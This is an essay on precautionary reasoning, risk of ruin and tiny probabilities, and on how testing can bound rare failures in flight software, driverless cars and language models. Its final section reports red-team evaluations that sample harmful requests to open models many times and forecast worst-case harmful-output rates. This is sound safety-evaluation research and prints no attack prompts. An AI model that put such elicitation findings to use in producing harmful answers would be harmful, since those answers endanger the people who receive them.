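Averages over many parallel cases hide the risk of ruin. Suppose a bet has a 99% chance of increasing a gambler's fortune by 5% and a 1% chance of wiping it out. The average fortune grows by almost 4% a round. If 1,000 gamblers start with $100 each and bet everything 100 times, they end up with about $4,800 on average, but about 634 of them have nothing and the other 366 have about $13,150 each. After 1,000 rounds, all of them are almost certainly bankrupt, even though the expected fortune has kept growing. A tax authority with a share in every fortune might like the bet at first, but a single gambler who cannot start again should not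 keep taking it.

This example is a good argument against averaging money but a weaker one against averaging welfare. In the welfare function that economists used for the household facing a 90% loss, losing everything is already infinitely bad, so someone who used it would refuse the bet.

Taleb and colleagues go further and conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This follows only if the risk does not shrink towards zero. If the annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, the chance of surviving forever is about 61%. Society could also address the worry about one-off risks, without banning them all, by capping its total risk over time, much as Kinchin divided a national total among 100 British reactors.

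They also argue that ruin does infinite harm, because they measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite, so no benefit can outweigh it. But then a 1 in 10 risk of extinction and a 1 in a trillion risk have the same expected harm, and nobody can say which to reduce first. Humanity would probably not have lasted forever anyway, so the loss is enormous but finite. They also make a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because it also ends the future.

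Taleb and colleagues make a stronger point about scientific doubt. They argue that when ruin is possible, doubt about climate models is a reason for more caution, whereas people who distrust the models often conclude that governments should do less about climate change. Suppose ruin follows if some quantity rises by at least five units, and the forecast is a bell curve centred on no change with a standard deviation of one unit. The chance of ruin is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the forecasters are less certain and use a standard deviation of two units, the chance rises to about 1 in 160. Greater uncertainty also makes very good outcomes more likely, but a society that has been destroyed cannot benefit from them. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* argues that when the possible harm has no clear limit, precaution is often necessary and not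 a second-best substitute for scientific confidence.

### Which activities could cause ruin

Taleb and colleagues apply their rule where harm can spread through the whole system and its distribution has a fat tail. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are regional and well studied, so Taleb and colleagues leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis. They also exempt vaccines. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because modified plants can cross-breed with wild ones, after which nobody can recall them, and because farmers plant single crops over huge areas. Almost 90% of US corn was genetically modified in 2014.

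The test is practical because scientists can often tell whether an effect would spread without knowing how likely it is to do harm. But a modified gene could reach every maize field on Earth and do little damage, so the argument also needs a plausible account of how the gene's spread could ruin the food supply.

Weitzman was less worried about genetically modified crops because so many mutations had already undergone natural selection. Taleb and colleagues respond that natural selection tests changes slowly and locally, and that an engineer who puts a fish gene into a tomato bypasses that process.

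In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein said that genetically modified crops and nuclear power look "badly out of date" as examples of catastrophic threats. Taleb and colleagues give little weight to a record without disasters, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. That is true of one round, but someone who survived thirty, with one bullet in six chambers each time, would have beaten odds of more than 200 to 1 and should suspect that the gun was empty. Similarly, decades of safe harvests are good evidence against a high yearly risk, but not against a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

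### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) proposes a narrower rule, which is to use maximin (choosing the option whose worst case is least bad) only under certain conditions. In an example of his that Sunstein quotes, option A will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B looks wiser if you know nothing about the odds, but you might well choose A if you knew that it carried only a 1 in 10 million chance of the bullet and that B would almost certainly bring the slap.

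Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. He argued that decision-makers should use maximin if they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and cannot accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The threat must also be realistic. Gardiner argued that climate change meets these conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions.

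Sunstein doubts that people care so little about the gains. Very rapid emissions cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty. Eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. When people have little to lose by being careful, Gardiner's rule is almost trivial, since nobody needs a special principle to justify paying $1 to remove an unknown danger of catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) instead argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle.

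Some economists also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection where nobody knows the probabilities, because it depends on knowing them. But he accepts a version of it when regulators know that a disaster's probability lies between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%, because an unqualified maximin rule would then require them to eliminate even a very small risk at any price.

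Sunstein suggests that regulators who can't assign probabilities should compare how much worse an option's worst case is than the alternative's with how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or losses of up to $10 million, while a ban would bring neither. A regulator who followed maximin, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would ban it, which seems foolish. If the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion, a ban would be much easier to justify.

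*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes another approach, which gives the worst case extra weight but still counts the other outcomes. One way is to square the probability of the good outcome and give the remaining weight to the bad one. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of gaining 10 units of welfare and a 1% chance of losing 500. Its ordinary expected value is 4.9. Squaring gives the good outcome a weight of about 98% and the bad one about 2%, which lowers the value to slightly below zero, so the project should not go ahead. If the chance of the loss were one in a billion, the project would easily pass, but someone following maximin would still reject it.

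### Sunstein's two principles

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein separates irreversible harm from catastrophic harm, which the Rio wording treats together. Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators would take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. They could use his later comparison of gains and losses to decide how far those precautions should go.

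His *Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle* makes a rule of paying to keep options open when a harm cannot be undone. Suppose flooding a valley for a reservoir would bring $60 million in benefits, but there is a 10% chance that a plant found only there could yield a drug worth $500 million. Flooding the valley now is worth $10 million on average. A $5 million study would settle the question. Nine times out of ten the reservoir would go ahead, for a net gain of $55 million, and otherwise the government would keep the plant and lose only the cost of the study. Studying first is therefore worth $49 million on average. (The example uses known odds to keep the arithmetic simple.)

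If botanists could replant the species elsewhere, the study would be worth much less. But delay can also do irreversible harm, since a town that runs out of water while it waits for the study may lose people and businesses for good. Sunstein's principle therefore favours delay only when the losses from waiting are smaller than the value of the option.

### Precaution can also kill

A ban on a new source of medicine, food or energy can lead to deaths. Golden rice is a common example, because scientists modified it to contain a precursor of vitamin A, which many poor people lack. Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that genetically modified crops would prevent hunger, and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say other remedies exist, such as adding vitamins to ordinary food. They also calculate that the corn the United States was turning into ethanol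 could feed two-thirds of a billion people.

That reply works if the other remedies reach the people who need them, because the ban then does little harm. If they do not, some people will go without the vitamin because of a danger nobody has measured, and Taleb and colleagues have to rely on the claim that no number of local deaths can outweigh a chance of global ruin.

The objection is more serious when refusing a technology also increases the risk of ruin. Suppose a society faces a 1% yearly risk of ruin from natural causes. A new technology would cut that risk to 0.1% a year, but has a one-off 1% chance of causing ruin itself. The society has about a 90% chance of surviving a century with the technology and about 37% without it. A rule against every action that could cause ruin would forbid the technology.

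Taleb and colleagues distrust such interventions because side effects in a complex system are hard to foresee. They would rather stop the activity that creates the danger, or put up barriers to keep harm from spreading. This is sensible advice about dangers that people create, but asteroids and supervolcanoes don't come from any activity that people could stop.

Sunstein raises the problem of limited money. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and 20 other hazards that are extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. Officials who followed maximin would spend on the possible catastrophes first. Preventing even one might use up the budget, leaving nothing for the hazards that are 90% likely.

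Gardiner's rule mostly avoids these objections because it applies only when people lose little by being careful. Sunstein's principles avoid them as long as regulators count the downsides of the precautions. An absolute ban is defensible only when the cautious option carries no comparable risk of ruin, and even then people have to accept whatever they lose because of the ban.

### Almost any act has an imaginable worst case

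Someone with enough imagination can connect almost any decision to a catastrophe. Approving a new crop might lead to ecological collapse, but banning it might lead to a famine, a war over food and then a nuclear exchange. If both options could end in extinction, they have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Defenders of precaution reply that only plausible catastrophes count. Hopster lists several names for this requirement, including an "anti-paranoia requirement" and a limit to "realistic outcomes". Taleb and colleagues use their test of spread for the same purpose. They say that critics who object that caution would stop anyone from crossing the road confuse personal risk with systemic risk, because a pedestrian's mistake does not kill everyone else.

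Sunstein points out that a regulator must already know something about a threat's probability to dismiss it as unrealistic, yet Gardiner's rule is for people who lack reliable probabilities. Gardiner can answer that people often know something about how likely a threat is even when they can't give a number. A virologist may know how a virus could become more contagious, and have seen related viruses do so, without being able to estimate the yearly probability. The same virologist can reject a scenario that has no such mechanism.

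Gardiner's rule is therefore still defensible, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. The Wingspread wording is defensible only with a similar restriction, since almost any activity raises some threat of harm. Testing whether a harm would spread excludes personal risks but helps less with far-fetched global ones, because someone who makes up a catastrophe can also make up a way for it to spread.

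### Resilience when the threat is unknown

Even regulators who take only plausible threats seriously may guard against the wrong ones. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. He argued that societies should rely mainly on resilience when they cannot predict what will go wrong.

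Suppose a country faces ten equally likely and equally damaging threats, exactly one of which will happen. For the same money, it can either prevent any two or build resilience to all ten, with hospitals, food reserves and spare power lines that would halve the damage from whichever one happens. Prevention reduces the expected damage by 20%, and resilience by 50%. But if officials knew which threat was coming, they could prevent it and avoid all the damage. Resilience would also fail to save the country if half the damage were enough to destroy it.

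Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with policies that reduce uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

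Their argument depends on society having time to adapt. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must redesign their work around it and regulators slow its use where mistakes are dangerous. They cite automated trading, which probably contributed to the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash". Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers. That worked because the markets survived and people could learn from the crash. Some of the essay's evidence for slow adoption is also old, such as its figures from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

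Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of escaping human control could agree with them about the median and still want strong precautions. Their warning about drastic measures is a reason to consider what those measures would sacrifice if the danger never materialised, but it does not show that the danger is small enough to rely on resilience instead.

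The disagreement with Taleb and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they too want barriers that keep failures local so that people can learn from them. Sunstein counts resilience among the possible precautions against climate change. The case for resilience is therefore a good argument against precaution that relies only on prediction and prevention, but not against precaution to avoid harm from which nobody could recover, provided people know enough about the threat to prevent it.

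### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Suppose someone says there is a 1 in 10^20 chance that a physics experiment will destroy a future in which 10^30 people would have lived. The expected loss is ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, so on this arithmetic a government should give up almost anything to stop the experiment. Philosophers call this reasoning *fanaticism*. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines it in terms of benefits, as the view that however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss the corresponding problem for losses.

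Some philosophers respond by ignoring very small probabilities. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat them as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his examples is Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If you maximize expected utility, you should hand over the wallet when the reward is large enough, even if the chance that the promise is true is minute. *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (Smith, 2014) takes a similar approach to very small probabilities and discusses gambles with no well-defined expected value.

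Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities has to choose a cut-off. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues use the same probability as an example of a risk that will eventually ruin anyone who keeps taking it.

The main objection to cut-offs is that someone can divide a large risk into parts that each fall below the line. Suppose every airline flight had a 1 in 20,000 chance of crashing. Each flight would be below Buffon's line, but with 100,000 flights a day there would be about five crashes daily. The risk of a single event can also be divided by time. If a dam has a 10% chance of collapsing next year, the chance in any particular hour is about 1 in 83,000. An analyst who listed each hour as a separate outcome could ignore the risk of collapse. Cox and Baybutt found the same weakness in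 Farmer's line.

A defender of cut-offs can reply that people should combine related risks before comparing them with the cut-off. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers seat belts, which reduce a person's overall risk even though the danger on one trip is tiny. But people still have to decide how much to combine. If they consider only one hour, they ignore the dam, but almost any risk exceeds the cut-off if they include enough years or enough similar activities.

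A fixed probability threshold also gives odd results for risks close to it. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, reducing a risk from 1.01 to 0.99 in 10,000 would count as eliminating it, while reducing it from 0.99 in 10,000 to zero would count for nothing. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* objects that such a rule gives no guidance, or bad guidance, on choices where every probability is below the threshold.

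Avoiding fanaticism is difficult even without a fixed line. Most people would say that halving the probability of a loss while making it 100 times larger makes the prospect worse. Starting from a certain loss, 20 such steps lead to about a one-in-a-million chance of a loss 10^40 times larger. Anyone who agrees at every step must prefer the original certain loss to this tiny chance, unless they deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Beckstead and Thomas argue that no theory avoids all the uncomfortable conclusions.

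Rethink Priorities prefers to round down because evidence about extremely unlikely events is often too coarse to give them a definite probability, and zero is then sometimes a reasonable estimate. On this view, a regulator could dismiss the claim about the physics experiment but still consider a well-measured asteroid risk, even a very small one.

The version of precaution that treats ruin as an infinite loss fares worst here, because it makes no probability above zero small enough to ignore. According to Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Weitzman described the dismal theorem as a strong form of precaution. The theorem has a similar problem unless someone caps the loss. Gardiner's rule avoids the problem if regulators judge whether a threat is realistic from the evidence for it, without a fixed numerical threshold. Sunstein's approach avoids it if they apply a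 similar test before comparing gains with losses.

But the evidence about a new technology can also be too coarse for anyone to put a definite probability on its dangers. A regulator who rounded down could approve a technology that Taleb and colleagues would ban for the same lack of evidence. A useful test is whether anyone can explain how the harm would happen. The stranger who wants your wallet has given no explanation, whereas a virologist can describe step by step how an engineered virus might spread around the world.

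## How much testing shows that a severe failure is rare

Anyone who wants to weigh, cap or insure against a rare harm needs to know roughly how often it happens. One can run the system and count the failures, but for severe harms the count is usually zero. That can mean that the system is extremely safe or that it hasn't been observed for long enough.

### The rule of three

If a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a clean record, statisticians usually take the upper bound on *p* to be the largest value that would make the record at least 5% likely. That value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call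 the *rule of three*.

After 1,000 clean trials, for example, testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 3 times in 1,000. If they see one failure, the bound rises to 4.7/*n*. (The 95% describes the method, not the system. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. To get from there to the probability that a particular system is safe, testers also need a starting belief about it.)

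Service B from the opening example fails once in ten million cases, and each failure costs $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 a case. A test of 10,000 cases with no failures shows only that the service fails less than 3 times in 10,000, which allows an expected loss of up to $3,000 a case. Showing the true rate would take 30 million cases without a failure, and the service has a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many.

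### Flight software

By the rule of three, software must run for three billion hours without a failure to show that it meets the aviation ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running at once.

The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in its whole life, which is a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that the system meets the target.

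*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines some possible ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it is found and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But by then failures would be so rare that waiting for the last bug to cause one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across six such programs, the estimated wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

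Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that show up often and leaves a large number that hardly ever do. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

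Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers can check each version's failure rate but not the independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to go wrong in the same places. The two backup pumps had the same problem, and a short test can miss it. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of the three fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer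 who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a failure-free test should raise an observer's confidence in software. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give the software an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. In a simple version of their formula, an observer who believed before the test that the software had an even chance of running a million hours without failure should raise that figure only to 1,001,000 after the same 1,000 hours. Nearly all of that confidence preceded the test, so it must rest on other grounds.

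### What certifiers rely on instead

The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical limit on software errors, because its writers did not trust any method of estimating them. It called for good practice and thorough documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a compromise in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical control systems. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

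Good practice probably makes software safer, but nobody knows by how much. Even if ten earlier projects had all met the target using the same method, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the eleventh will meet it at only 11 in 12. Usually nobody can show that the earlier projects met it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that after two decades the industry had still collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices work.

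British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s was more cautious. Under it, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that claim with about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the plant's designers have to get any further safety from other equipment, such as a separate shutdown system. This seems to be the soundest of the approaches, because it doesn't depend on a number that nobody can verify. But the limit is hard to keep to. By 2011 the design for a new British reactor required its protection system to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

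Some engineers think certifiers should stop asking for failure probabilities because nobody can demonstrate them. Littlewood and Strigini reply that showing how limited the grounds for confidence are is still useful, because society can then decide openly whether to accept a new system on weaker evidence, at least in its first years, or do without it.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are much more common than air crashes caused by software, so testing is more promising for driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

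A good car could easily fail this test. One exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time because it was involved in a death. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, at the usual statistical standards, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of these cars accurately until a great many are already on the road.

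Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows Waymo's own figures beside those from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Both count crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
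|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower |

**Minor crashes.** There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer minor crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a lower rate in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and a 4% higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's many small scrapes an ordinary driver would have reported. That is partly guesswork, but the overall difference is too large for guesswork to explain all of it. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

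Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance can't plausibly account for that difference. Figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because it had no such crashes there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

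Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August 2026 and attributed none to Waymo. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver reportedly struck a pedestrian, whose body hit the side of a Waymo.

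At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If all three collisions count, Waymo's true rate could still be nearly three times the national rate, or far below it. If none counts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate. But the national rate includes deaths that were someone else's fault, so excluding them only for Waymo makes its cars look safer by comparison. Either way, the record does not yet show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

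The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo's figures exclude freeways. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with very low speed limits, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Jacobs also notes that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

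Strigini raised a more basic issue in a December 2025 exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He agreed with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but noted that their calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that mileage is the only evidence. Waymo, however, regularly updates its software and pools the miles from different versions. Miles driven with an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the update didn't introduce a new danger.

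### When small failures predict large ones

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, but only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show the same for injuries. The injury test is 70 times shorter because human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death. Using the injury test to infer the death rate assumes that this ratio is the same for self-driving vehicles.

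Using minor crashes to estimate severe ones is reasonable when the same cause produces both. Following too closely dents bumpers at low speed and sometimes kills people at high speed, so a system that keeps its distance should reduce both kinds of crash. Even then, the ratio of severe to minor crashes can change if the system prevents some types of crash more than others. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human rate, but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below it. The effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people. Waymo's overall injury figure understated its improvement in serious crashes.

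In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its improving personal injury record as a sign that its processes were safe. Handrails and protective boots prevent falls and cuts, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

Driverless cars have had failures of this kind too. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recall that a car run by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. That crash was enough to end Cruise's programme, as a pedestrian's death in 2018 had ended Uber's. A low rate of minor collisions is little evidence of how a car will behave after it has hit someone.

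### Learning more from each test

**Near misses** are events that could have caused harm but didn't, and they usually far outnumber accidents. US regulators found that Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these events would not appear in its crash rates. The company finished installing a software fix in November 2025. A year later, regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

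To estimate an accident rate from near misses, an analyst has to know how often similar events end in an accident. If cars passed stopped buses 100 times without hitting anyone, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 3% of such passes end in a collision. The analyst also has to assume that people report near misses consistently, since reports may rise because danger has increased or just because people are reporting more honestly. Near misses are therefore more useful for identifying a specific danger than for estimating how likely it is to kill someone.

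Engineers can stress-test a bridge by loading it with twice the weight it will ever carry. If it holds, they can be confident about ordinary traffic, because a bridge that supports 100 tonnes will also support 50. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity. A program can handle a heavy workload and then fail on a light one that contains an unusual combination of inputs.

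**Accelerated testing.** A system that acts rarely in real life may be quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software handles one input a day and testers can run an input every tenth of a second, they could check a failure rate of about one in ten billion hours in just over a year. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. Testers can instead run many simulated copies at once, which faster computers have made much cheaper, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a condition that makes the software fail, running it for another billion hours won't remove that doubt.

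Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs into the road once in every 10,000 miles. A car that handles 30,000 simulated cases without a collision has shown as much about this danger as 300 million miles of ordinary driving would. The tester needs to know how often the situation arises, and the result says nothing about dangers that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo used this approach when it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. But those were crashes that people had caused, and a machine may have different ones. (Forecasts of rare outputs from language models, a related technique, come up in the next discussion.)

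A simple program, a small change to a trusted product, or a mathematical proof can justify confidence before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that such evidence about the design bears mainly on whether the software has any faults. If engineers had good reason to be 99% sure that a program had no faults, it would have at least a 99% chance of never failing because of one, however long it ran. No feasible amount of testing could support that claim. But someone has to justify the 99%, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

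## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

Developers of language models have much the same problem as the makers of flight software. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts, the rule of three implies only that it gives them to fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts. At a billion prompts a day, it could still give up to about a million harmful answers.

In one way, though, a language model is easier to study than an aircraft. It normally picks each word at random from a list of probabilities, which the developer can read. The developer can also send the same prompt thousands of times, or compare the model with an altered copy. These measurements can show how close the model came to giving a harmful answer, even when every answer in a test is safe.

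### Making the same request 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. A language model classified which answers were harmful.

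| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single try | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are shares of requests, not of answers. A request is included even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were harmless. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B means that for about three-quarters of these requests, at least one person would probably get a harmful answer if 10,000 people each asked once. It doesn't mean that the model usually complies.

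The judge has to be extremely accurate for these figures to be meaningful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to answer 63% of the requests harmfully at least once. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. Even if every flag on that model was a mistake, and the mistakes were spread evenly across requests, the judge was wrong only about once in 50,000 answers. At that rate, mistakes would account for 18% of requests, well below the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's answers may have been harder to judge, but most of the increase is probably real.

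### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A developer who repeats known requests learns little about prompts that users haven't sent yet, and a few of those may be far more dangerous than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how dangerous the worst of these new prompts will be. They start from each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour.

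Their forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of what one measures. Under fairly general conditions, the largest measurements also settle into one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel, and proceed as follows:

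1. Measure the elicitation probability, *p*, of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the Gumbel pattern implies that ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, a straight line that slopes downwards.
4. Find the *a* and *b* that best fit the ten highest scores in the test.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, find the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Then convert it back to a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

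Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for prompts that are ten times rarer. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 10^−4.5, or 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. Someone who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful output.

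Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of trials, with samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they report that 72% were. The average error in those trials was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method fits a line to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change the slope considerably.

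They compared these forecasts with a *log-normal* fit, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. It underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, while the extreme-value method did so 34% of the time. The gap was wider when they forecast what share of prompts would have an elicitation probability above a set level, such as 50%. The extreme-value forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal ones by a factor of at least 2,000. Most test prompts are ordinary, so ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of the bell curve, but they are a poor guide to the worst ones.

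Forecasts that are too low only 34% of the time, rather than the half expected of unbiased forecasts, lean towards caution, which is safer when the harm is severe. But Jones and colleagues also found that the overestimates grew as they forecast for larger numbers of prompts. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, because finding the true answer for billions would cost too much, whereas forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

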